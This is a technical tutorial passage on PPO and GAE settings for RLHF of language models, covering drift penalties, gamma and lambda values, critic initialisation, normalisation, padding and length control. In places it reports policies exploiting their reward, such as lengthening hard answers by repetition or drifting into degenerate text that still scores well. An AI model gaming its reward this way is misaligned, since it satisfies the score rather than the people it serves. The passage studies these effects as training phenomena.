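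### Adding a drift penalty to the example

The four-token response in the previous section had a score of 1 and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the score now comes from a reward model and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. The log ratio is positive where the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. Gamma is still 1, lambda is 0.95, and the critic's predictions are unchanged.

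| Token | Log ratio | Reward | Prediction before it | TD residual | Advantage | Critic's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.355 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.10 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.289 | 0.889 |
| 3 | −0.8 | +0.04 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.621 | 1.021 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.190 | 0.990 |

The policy is about seven times as likely as the reference model to pick the second token, and the penalty lowers that token's advantage from 0.361 to 0.289. The first token's advantage falls slightly more, by 0.087, because GAE adds 95% of the second token's penalty to the first token's own penalty of 0.02. An accurate critic's value estimates would already include the expected penalties, because its training targets include them, so only the unexpected part would lower the first token's advantage. As Lambert points out, GRPO usually puts the penalty directly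 into the loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantage.

The penalty's effect seems to depend on its weight. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter chat models on human preferences and found that a token-level penalty with a weight of 0.05 was critical for stable training. They note that researchers at Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Larger weights kept the policy closer to the reference model and gave lower reward-model scores.

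A penalty of 0.05 does not always keep the KL divergence low, though. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation work with openly available models and the same penalty weight. Two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs succeeded by the training objective, since their rewards were higher even after the penalty. But GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy ran words together without spaces. Better advantage estimates would not have fixed this, because GAE can only distribute the reward it gets.

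### The origin of gamma 1 and lambda 0.95

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied PPO to GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices among four candidate texts. They set gamma to 1 and used the default values of PPO2, an existing implementation, for the parameters they do not list, including lambda. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues reported a gamma of 1 and a lambda of 0.95. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues say that they applied no discount when estimating advantages, but they give no value for lambda.

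Only one of these three papers documents the pair that later became standard. Huang and colleagues adopted it for their reproduction, and summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. They did not try other lambdas. Zheng and colleagues used a lambda of 0.9, saying that this followed most earlier PPO work. They plotted the critic's values and advantages for several settings. A lambda of 0 gave less variance but was numerically less stable in training, and a lambda of 1 gave more variance. The plots don't show which setting produces better responses, so they give no reason to prefer either 0.9 or 0.95.

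| Source | Reward | Longest response, in tokens | Gamma | Lambda | Weight of drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Human preferences | 24 for story continuations, 75 for summaries | 1 | Not stated | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries, adjusted during training for continuations |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human preferences | 48 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Human preferences | About 1,000 | 1 | Not stated | 0.02 |
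| Huang and colleagues | Human preferences | 53 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| NVIDIA, example recipe | Verifiable (mathematics) | 14,336 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The last row shows the values used for a very different task. NVIDIA's library, NeMo RL, uses a gamma of 1 and a lambda of 0.95 for mathematics problems whose answers are checked automatically, with no drift penalty and a length limit about 300 times that of the summaries. It also offers separate lambdas for the policy and the critic, and a lambda that depends on response length, but both options are off in the example recipe. In other libraries, the user has to choose the values. For example, *estimate_advantages* in version 0.4 of PyTorch's torchtune library has no default for gamma or lambda.

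### Starting the critic

The critic usually starts with the reward model's weights, which are easy to copy because both networks read text and return a number. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and kept the critic separate from the policy so that early critic updates would not damage the policy's language skills. In their comparison, separate networks achieved clearly higher reward than a single shared one. Ouyang and colleagues started a 6-billion-parameter critic from a reward model of the same size and used it for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. They decided against a larger reward model partly because its training was less stable, which made it a poorer starting point for a critic.

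A reward model is trained to score finished responses, but a critic has to score unfinished ones. Huang and colleagues printed a reward model's output after each token of one summary, and it was −4.87 after the first token, −7.04 a few tokens later and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. Only the last number is meaningful, because the reward model's training loss applies only at that token. A critic copied from this model starts with large negative predictions for nearly every prefix and has to unlearn them. This mismatch can do serious harm on long responses. Huang and colleagues still recommend starting the critic this way, citing earlier work in which it improved the first policy updates and reduced drift.

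Zheng and colleagues compared this initialisation with starting the critic from the supervised chat model plus a new, random output layer. The two versions differed early in training but converged to similar results. Training the critic alone before the first policy update made more difference and gave steadier runs. They recommend doing this in place of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate. NeMo RL has a setting for the number of critic-only steps, but the example recipe sets it to zero. Their evidence is training curves on a subset of their Chinese data, and they did not always train to the best result, so it is stronger evidence about stability than about the quality of the final model.

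### Normalising advantages and rewards

Most implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by the standard deviation, which practitioners call "whitening". According to Lambert, batches with uniformly high or low rewards would otherwise produce outsized gradients.

Subtracting the mean is like using a constant baseline, so with a large batch it has almost no effect on the expected gradient. It can still reverse the direction of an individual token's update. In the example above, all four advantages are positive, but if that response were the entire batch, the mean would be 0.364 and the standard deviation 0.159, and the normalised advantages would be −0.05, −0.47, 1.61 and −1.09. Three of the four tokens would become less likely, although the response scored higher than the critic predicted. A real batch has hundreds of responses, good and bad, and the mean is usually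 close to zero. If the critic's predictions are too low everywhere, the mean is well above zero, and subtracting it removes the part of the error that all tokens share.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the length of the batch's gradient but not its direction. A batch whose advantages are all tiny therefore gets the same overall weight as one with large differences between good and bad tokens. If the tiny advantages are mostly critic error, the division amplifies that error.

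Some programs whiten the rewards as well, before GAE. Huang and colleagues tested this for summaries. It made the summaries shorter and lowered the rate at which the judge preferred them, but among summaries of similar length it made little difference. The code they print suggests a possible reason, which they did not test. It subtracts the mean reward per token, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the original mean back. Take a batch in which every summary has 40 tokens, a score of 2 and no drift charge. The mean reward per token is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.312. Whitening turns the final reward of 2 into about 6.3, and each of the other 39 rewards from 0 into

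$$\frac{0 - 0.05}{0.312} + 0.05 \approx -0.11.$$

When the average score is positive, each extra token now lowers the total reward. This gives a policy trained on such rewards an incentive to stop early that was not in the reward model's score.

Zheng and colleagues preferred to control the scale through the rewards. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not visibly improve stability in their runs, but normalising the scores and then clipping them to a fixed range did. Strict clipping of the advantages had a similar effect. They advise against combining these measures because some of them interfered with each other.

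### Clipping the critic's loss

PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy, and many programs limit the critic in the same way. With $V_{\text{old}}$ for the stored prediction and $\hat{G}$ for the target, the loss for one prefix is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big[(V - \hat{G})^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon_v) - \hat{G}\big)^2\Big].$$

In the example, the first prefix has a stored prediction of 0.5 and a target of 0.855. If $\varepsilon_v$ is 0.2, both terms shrink as the prediction rises towards 0.7. Above 0.7, the clipped term stays at $(0.7 - 0.855)^2$ and is the larger of the two. Its gradient is zero, so training on this prefix stops raising the prediction until the next batch.

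The value-clipping limit is in the same units as the score. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 0.2, which is a fifth of the range for a check that returns 0 or 1 but small for the reward model they used as an example. If the limit held exactly, a critic would need about 28 batches to climb from −4.87 to 0.65. Their runs had nearly 2,000 batches, so the delay was short, but it falls early in training, when the critic's predictions are worst. NeMo RL leaves value clipping off by default and sets it to 0.2 in the example recipe, which also rescales scores from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. Zheng and colleagues found that value clipping conflicted with operations on the advantages, and their final recipe instead combines value clipping with normalised and clipped rewards.

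### Padding

Responses differ in length, but a batch is a rectangular array, so programs fill the space after shorter responses with padding tokens. A mask marks which positions hold real tokens. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes several that come from not applying the mask, such as computing either network's loss on padding, or placing the score in the last column of the array instead of at the last token of the response.

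The misplaced score is especially harmful with GAE, and the program reports no error. Suppose a response ends 100 positions before the last column, and the critic outputs 0 on padding. The recursion multiplies the score by 0.95 at each padding position, so only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of it reaches the last real token. That token's advantage is then computed almost as if the response had scored zero.

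Padding also distorts the normalisation if its zeros enter the mean and standard deviation. The mask is optional in the torchtune function, and a user who omits it gets an average over every position. NeMo RL carries the recursion's running totals unchanged across masked positions, so GAE skips them without adding false residuals. This also handles multi-turn conversations, where text the policy did not write comes between its own tokens.

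### Responses cut off before they end

Every run has a length limit, and some responses reach it before the policy emits the end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues call the reward undefined in such cases, because the reward model's training determines its output only at the end-of-sequence token.

One solution is a fixed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to summaries without a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and to story continuations without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary that had not ended within 53 tokens, and suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. Whether −1 works as a penalty depends on how other responses score. Ziegler and colleagues had normalised their scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so −1 was below average. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a finished summary from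 the supervised model scores −3.4. On that prompt, a policy that could do no better than −3.4 would score higher by never finishing. Their trained models did learn to end every summary, which they attribute to using different tokens for padding and for the end of a response. If one token is used for both, masking the padding during supervised training also masks the end token, and the model never learns to stop.

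Another option is to leave the terminal reward at 0. With a correctness check, an unfinished response then gets the same reward as a failed one. With a reward model whose scores are shifted so that human-written summaries average 0, an unfinished summary gets the same reward as an average human-written one.

The third option is to bootstrap. The program treats the cut as an interruption and uses the critic's prediction for the next prefix in place of the missing score. Suppose the limit cuts off the four-token response after its last token, the critic predicts 0.7 for the prefix at that point, and there is no drift penalty. With lambda at 0.95, the advantages are:

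| Treatment of the cut | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of −1 | −1.27 | −1.44 | −1.31 | −1.80 |
| Terminal reward of 0 | −0.41 | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.80 |
| Bootstrapping from 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.10 |

The same tokens with the same critic get opposite updates. Bootstrapping is the right choice if the limit exists only to save computation and the response could have continued in actual use. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is a failure, and bootstrapping keeps the policy from being penalised for it. With bootstrapping, no observed score enters the estimate. Even at lambda 1, the first token's advantage is $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, the difference between two predictions, so lambda 1 no longer keeps the critic's errors from biasing the gradient.

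NeMo RL can also filter over-long responses out of the loss, so the policy isn't trained on them. The example recipe instead penalises responses that run into the last 2,048 of the 14,336 permitted tokens.

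## Why is the discount factor set to 1 for text?

Developers nearly always train language models with a gamma of 1, whereas the simulated robots in the 2015 experiments did best with values between 0.96 and 0.995. The difference is mostly due to when the rewards arrive. It also depends on which of two easily confused purposes the discount serves.

### A goal or an approximation

Sometimes the discount is part of the goal because a reward is worth more the sooner it comes, and $\gamma$ specifies how much more. For a response of $T$ tokens with a single terminal reward $R$, the discounted goal is to maximise the average of $\gamma^{T-1}R$, so a correct answer loses a little value with every extra token.

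Schulman and colleagues had an undiscounted goal and used a lower $\gamma$ only to reduce noise. With $\gamma$ below 1, effects that appear much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after an action hardly count. The value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$.

These purposes lead to different updates. The gradient of the discounted goal gives every token in a response the same weight, $\gamma^{T-1}R$ before subtracting a baseline. GAE with lambda at 1 gives token $t$ the weight $\gamma^{T-t}R$, which grows towards the end of the response. For a correct response of 1,000 tokens, with a reward of 1 and a gamma of 0.999, the discounted goal gives every token a weight of 0.37, while GAE's weights rise from 0.37 for the first token to 1 for the last. The two methods weight early tokens differently relative to late ones, but they rank the possible next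 tokens at any one prefix the same way, because their weights there differ only by the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$.

A developer who wants the discounted goal can therefore multiply the final score by $\gamma^{T-1}$ and leave $\gamma$ at 1 inside GAE. Schulman and colleagues mention more generally that moving the discount into the reward turns a discounted problem into an undiscounted one.

### Why robots benefit and text does not

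Some robot tasks have no natural end. A robot that earns 1 point per step for staying upright would have an infinite return if it never fell, and a discount factor of 0.99 caps that return at 100. Yang and colleagues point out that text doesn't need such a cap, because every response has a finite length.

Discounting also helps in long episodes that do end, if rewards arrive throughout and the effect of an action fades. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step has independent noise with variance 1. A motor command raises the reward by 0.1 in each of the next 20 steps only. Without a discount, the command adds 2 to the return, which has a standard deviation of about 32. With a gamma of 0.99, the command still adds 1.82, but the standard deviation falls to about 7.

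When a text response has a single terminal reward, discounting has no irrelevant later rewards to remove. Suppose a token raises the chance of passing a check 500 tokens later from 50% to 60%. The signal is 0.1, and the noise, measured as the standard deviation of the outcome, is about 0.5. A gamma of 0.99 multiplies both by about 0.0066, so the signal remains a fifth of the noise. If the possible continuations differ in length, discounting adds some noise because it gives passing responses different rewards depending on their length.

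A gamma below 1 also makes the critic's task harder. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the critic only has to predict the chance of passing when gamma is 1. When gamma is lower, it also has to predict how many tokens remain. Even for a response that is certain to pass, the correct prediction at a gamma of 0.999 rises from 0.37 to 1 over the last 1,000 tokens.

### How quickly the reward shrinks

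The table shows how much of a terminal reward remains for a token at various distances from the end.

| Distance from the end, in tokens | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 8,000 | Practically 0 | 0.03% | 45% |

A gamma of 0.99 was reasonable for a walking robot, but in an answer of 1,000 tokens it leaves the opening with almost no reward. The opening is often where the policy chooses its approach to the problem. To keep half the reward over 8,000 tokens, gamma has to be about 0.99991, and over 100,000 tokens about 0.999993. Normalising the advantages doesn't repair this, because it divides early and late tokens by the same number. (A lambda below 1 can cause a similar decay even when gamma is 1.)

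### How a discount changes the best response

At a gamma of 0.999, a correct answer with a score of 1 is worth 0.819 after 200 tokens and 0.670 after 400. Preferring the shorter method seems harmless when both are equally reliable, but the discount can also favour a less accurate method because it is shorter, as in the earlier example at a gamma of 0.99. Even at 0.999, a 200-token method that succeeds 75% of the time is worth slightly more than a 400-token method that succeeds 90% of the time (0.614 against 0.603).

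Negative scores reverse the effect on length. With gamma at 0.999, a wrong answer that scores −1 is worth −0.819 after 200 tokens and −0.670 after 400, so a policy that can't solve a problem gains by delaying the end of its response. A wrong answer that scores 0 is worth 0 at any length, so delay gains nothing. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't change how responses rank when gamma is 1, but it matters a great deal when gamma is lower. NVIDIA's example recipe for mathematics rescales passes and failures to 1 and −1, so lowering gamma there would reward the policy for prolonging wrong answers to hard problems.

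Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, deliberately built such an incentive into a verifiable reward for mathematics, so that a model would reason for longer when it was unlikely to be right. A correct answer scored 2 if very short and 1 near the maximum length, while a wrong answer scored −10 if very short and nearly 0 near the maximum. (A response that hit the limit scored −10.) This stabilised response length and training accuracy. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, and Yeo and colleagues had to add a penalty for repetition. The incentive came from the reward formula, not from gamma, but discounting a negative score creates the same kind of incentive.

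Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that negative rewards can encourage longer responses even when gamma is 1, if lambda is below 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response scored −0.5, and found that the policy loss fell as responses grew longer. The correlation is suggestive, but a lower average loss on long responses does not by itself push the policy towards them, because the gradient changes token probabilities, and the length of each sampled response is fixed in the loss formula.

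The sign problem is worse for reward models fitted to human preferences, because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose a 200-token response scores 2 and a 700-token response scores 3. Subtracting 5 from every score makes both scores negative but leaves the preferences unchanged.

| | 200-token response | 700-token response | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, γ = 1 | 2 | 3 | Longer |
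| Original scores, γ = 0.999 | 1.64 | 1.49 | Shorter |
| Scores minus 5, γ = 1 | −3 | −2 | Longer |
| Scores minus 5, γ = 0.999 | −2.46 | −0.99 | Longer |

Adding a constant to every reward score doesn't affect how responses rank when gamma is 1, but it can change which response ranks higher when gamma is 0.999. The common practice of centring the scores at 0 doesn't solve this, because discounting then favours shorter responses among those that score above average and longer ones among those that score below. This is probably the best reason to keep gamma at 1 in RLHF with a learned reward model, though it doesn't apply when the reward comes from a check that returns 0 or 1.

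### The effect on drift penalties

A discount also changes how much the score counts relative to the per-token penalties for drifting from the reference model. When gamma is 1, they all count equally. When gamma is below 1, a token's own penalty counts in full, later penalties count less, and the score at the end counts least.

Suppose a 1,000-token response receives a score of 2 at the end and a penalty of 0.0005 per token for drifting from the reference model, or 0.5 in total. With gamma at 1, the total penalty in the first token's return is 25% of the score. At 0.999, the score shrinks to 0.74 and the penalty to 0.32, which is 43% of the score. For the first token, this discount has the same effect as raising the penalty weight by about 70%, while for the last token it has no effect. At 0.99, the penalty contributes 0.05 to the size of the first token's return and the score contributes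 less than 0.0001. The policy would learn to start its answers just as the reference model does, however good or bad the result.

This problem doesn't arise if the program puts the drift penalty directly into the loss, as GRPO usually does, because gamma then doesn't apply to it. The same question comes up for any other reward term. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) chose not to discount the reward for correct formatting, noting that popular libraries discount all reward terms alike.

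### Separate discounts for correctness and repetition

Yeo and colleagues tested gamma inside the advantage estimator. They changed the GAE formula in PPO so that each type of reward had its own discount, with lambda at 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_l \sum_m \gamma_m^l\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t),$$

where $m$ runs over the types of reward. The correctness reward was the length-dependent one described above, and it arrived at the end. The repetition penalty was −0.05 on each token belonging to a repeated run of 40 tokens, so it arrived exactly where the fault occurred. They expected a low gamma to suit the repetition penalty, because it would concentrate the blame on the offending tokens.

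The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on long worked solutions from another model. Responses could be up to 14,336 tokens long, and all rewards were verifiable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and AIME 2024), one on applying scientific theorems (TheoremQA) and one on general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro).

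| Gamma for correctness | Gamma for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

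Discounting the correctness reward seriously hurt performance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model scored lower than before reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks, and with 0.999 it improved only on MATH-500. The evidence for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. A factor of 0.999 gave the best result on three benchmarks, but it beat 1 by at most 2.3 points, and 0.99 was worse than 1 on three of the four.

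With lower gammas for correctness, the model also used the word "alternatively" more often and dropped approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so the policy undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible. This explanation fits the arithmetic of discounting, but it may not be the only cause, because their reward also included large negative scores. With a gamma of 0.999, the −10 for reaching the length limit shrinks to less than 0.00001 in absolute value at the first token, so discounting removes most of the pressure to finish in time.

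These runs are strong evidence against using a discount factor typical of robotics in GAE for long reasoning. They don't show whether a much weaker discount, applied to the objective, could be useful.

### Discounting to shorten responses

One argument for a gamma below 1 is that it would discourage needlessly long answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that reasoning models can write at length even about 2 + 3, and that training on preferences has made models more verbose by exploiting small biases towards longer answers. The paper suggests that reasoning models may need discounts, although standard RLHF has done without them. Developers could also pair different gammas with different instructions during training, such as a strong discount with "Work as quickly as possible", so that users could choose the discount through their instructions.

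Ayoub and colleagues worked out when a discount shortens answers without making them less accurate. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be a policy's chance of success and $L$ the average length of its successful responses. For a gamma close to 1, the discounted goal is approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

As gamma approaches 1, the second term becomes negligible beside any difference in $p$, so length matters only when comparing equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies there is a threshold below 1 such that, when gamma is between this threshold and 1, the best policy under the discounted objective is the one with the shortest successful responses among the most accurate policies.

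A convenient gamma such as 0.999 may be below the theorem's threshold. The error in the approximation is at most $\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$, where $H$ is the maximum length. For 4,096 tokens, this bound is 8.4 at a gamma of 0.999, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. At 0.99999 it is below 0.001. The theorem also concerns the best policy in the set, which training may not find. Ayoub and colleagues choose gamma by trial, lowering it until training accuracy starts to fall.

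Their experiments used GRPO, which has no critic, and verifiable rewards for mathematics. They multiplied the correctness reward of the whole response by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, excluding the final answer, so all tokens in a response still shared the same advantage. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 points, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or even zeros from long numbers. They also tied the policy to a periodically updated reference model to stop the policy from collapsing into very short answers.

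| Model | Benchmark | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 1,060 | 708 | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 1,264 | 800 | 14.0% | 19.3% |
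| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 798 | 684 | 35.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 891 | 700 | 10.0% | 10.7% |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these comparisons, with little change in accuracy. Phi-4's gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. The results apply to a well-tuned discount, because Ayoub and colleagues chose the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. In separate runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower gammas kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

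The contrast with Yeo and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two setups differed. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the training objective but not the credit assigned within a response. They scored failed responses 0, and their responses averaged at most about 1,300 tokens. Yeo and colleagues discounted inside the estimator, used negative scores and allowed up to 14,336 tokens. No single difference explains the opposite results, but all of them favour the discounting used by Ayoub and colleagues.

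GRPO usually divides the scores in a group by their standard deviation, which can magnify small differences caused by discounting. For example, if a group consists of two correct responses, with 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, a gamma of 0.9999 gives them rewards of 0.905 and 0.896. After normalisation, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, identify this problem and solve it by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

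They also object that a single $\gamma$ puts the same pressure to be brief on easy and hard problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model instead starts each response by choosing one of three modes. A correct answer earns $1.3\gamma^L$ in the quickest mode, where $\gamma$ is about 0.99984, and $1.2\gamma^L$ in the middle mode, where $\gamma$ is about 0.99994. Here $L$ is the number of tokens after the choice. In the longest mode, a correct answer earns 1 regardless of length. The quickest mode therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers up to about 800 tokens, the middle mode up to about 3,000, and the longest mode beyond that.

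On MATH-500, average length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, or 41%, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The shorter length can't be attributed to discounting alone, because the training also imposed hard token limits on the two shorter modes and pushed the model to use all three. Kassenaar and colleagues also switched the discounts off for the last 30 of the 90 steps.

In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues call a gamma below 1 "largely unexplored" as a way to control length. That is too strong for GRPO with verifiable rewards, given the results from 2025. Kassenaar and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the survey, cite several methods of this kind in their August paper. The description is more accurate for critic-based training and most accurate for RLHF, since all the experiments above used automatic checks.

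### Discounting or an explicit length penalty

Most developers who want shorter answers subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as $R_{\text{acc}} - \alpha f(|y|)$, where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy, $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Both methods favour shorter correct responses when policies are equally accurate, but a flat penalty per token also applies to incorrect responses.

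*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a case in which a per-token penalty lowered accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GRPO on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. After 50 steps, its average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from $0.539 - 0.392 = 0.147$ to $0.356 - 0.147 = 0.209$, because the token penalty fell by more than the accuracy did.

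For each of the first tokens, a gamma of 0.995 would reduce the value of a correct answer by about as much as the flat penalty does. But the original model would have scored higher under the discount. If we treat every response as having the average length, its discounted value is $0.539 \times 0.995^{78.4} \approx 0.36$, and the shortened model's is $0.356 \times 0.995^{29.4} \approx 0.31$. The shortened model scored higher under the flat penalty because more than 40% of the original model's responses were wrong, and cutting those short saved tokens without losing any correct answers.

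A discount treats all problems alike in that each extra token reduces the expected reward by the same percentage. In absolute terms, the pressure to keep answers short is weaker on problems the policy seldom solves, and there is none on problems it never solves, because a reward of 0 stays 0 when discounted. But hard problems may also need longer answers, and a discount doesn't adjust for that.

Fatemi and colleagues make a related argument against flat per-token penalties. A model can learn to stop early to avoid the penalty, and no single penalty suits problems that need very different lengths. If a correct answer scores 1 and each token is penalised 0.005, a correct answer of 250 tokens scores −0.25, which is worse than giving up at once. With discounting, a correct answer never scores below 0. But they warn that discounting makes the reward too weak to reach the start of a long chain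 of reasoning, and they recommend lowering lambda instead. This problem is worst when gamma is applied inside GAE. Multiplying the whole response's reward by a discount keeps credit even within each response, although a very long correct answer can still score close to 0.

Explicit penalties are more flexible, however. Yang and colleagues list several that a single gamma can't reproduce. One penalises only tokens beyond a threshold, whereas a discount penalises every token from the start. Another follows a token budget stated in the prompt, and a third increases the penalty when responses exceed a target and reduces it when they are shorter. Penalties and discounts both need tuning. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), stronger penalties shortened responses faster in both designs tested, but accuracy also fell faster.

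Neither may be necessary. Fatemi and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on eight mathematics problems, using verifiable rewards and no explicit incentive for brevity. Its answers on MATH-500 shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Length fell more than in any of the discounting experiments above, and accuracy fell somewhat more too, but the models and starting lengths differ too much for a direct comparison.

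## Where do bias and variance come from when the score arrives at the end?

When gamma is 1 and the only reward is a score $R$ at the end of a response, GAE becomes simple enough to work out its bias and its noise separately. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, rearranged the estimator so that each of the critic's predictions appears only once. For a response of $T$ tokens, their version becomes

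$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The first two terms are the lambda-return, here a weighted average of the final score and the critic's later predictions.

### Which of the critic's errors cause bias

Let $e(s)$ be the critic's prediction at a prefix minus the true expected score. With an exact critic, the estimate equals the true advantage on average, so all of its expected error comes from $e$. Replacing $V$ by the true value plus $e$ gives

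$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t,a_t] - A(s_t,a_t) = -e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e(s_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t,a_t\Big].$$

The TD residuals lead to the same result. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, notes that the error in a residual is the next prefix's error minus the current prefix's. Each later error therefore enters the sum twice, first with a plus sign and then, one step later, with a minus sign and an extra factor of $\lambda$. This leaves a fraction $1-\lambda$ of each later error, so the two terms cancel completely only when $\lambda = 1$.

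The term $-e(s_t)$ acts as a baseline and cancels in the gradient. The later errors cause bias to the extent that they differ between the candidate tokens.

The bias from a critic's error depends on how long the error lasts as well as on its size. Suppose the critic overrates a response by 0.2 after a confident phrase. If the error disappears one token later, the bias in favour of the phrase's last token is only 0.01 at a lambda of 0.95. If the error lasts for 50 prefixes, the bias is $0.2 \times (1-0.95^{50})$, or about 0.185. At lambda 0 the bias is 0.2 in both cases, so a lambda of 0.95 removes most of the bias from the brief error but little from the persistent one.

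### How a constant error affects length

A critic that is wrong by the same amount $c$ at every prefix might seem harmless. But the sum in the bias formula has one term for each remaining prefix, and it comes to

$$c\,(1-\lambda^{T-t}).$$

This bias would cancel if all responses had the same length, but the policy decides when to stop. If it picks the end-of-sequence token, $T-t$ is 0 and the bias is 0. With a lambda of 0.95, the bias is $0.64c$ if the policy continues for another 20 tokens and $0.99c$ if it continues for another 100. The advantage estimates therefore favour continuing when the critic overestimates and stopping when it underestimates, even if the extra text makes no difference to the score.

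The bias levels off quickly as the number of remaining tokens grows. It is practically $c$ with either 500 or 5,000 tokens left, so a constant error hardly affects the choice between two long approaches. It mainly affects decisions to stop now or soon. A critic copied from a reward model can start with predictions that are far too low, which is one reason to expect the collapse in response length that the next section describes.

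### How much noise an exact critic leaves

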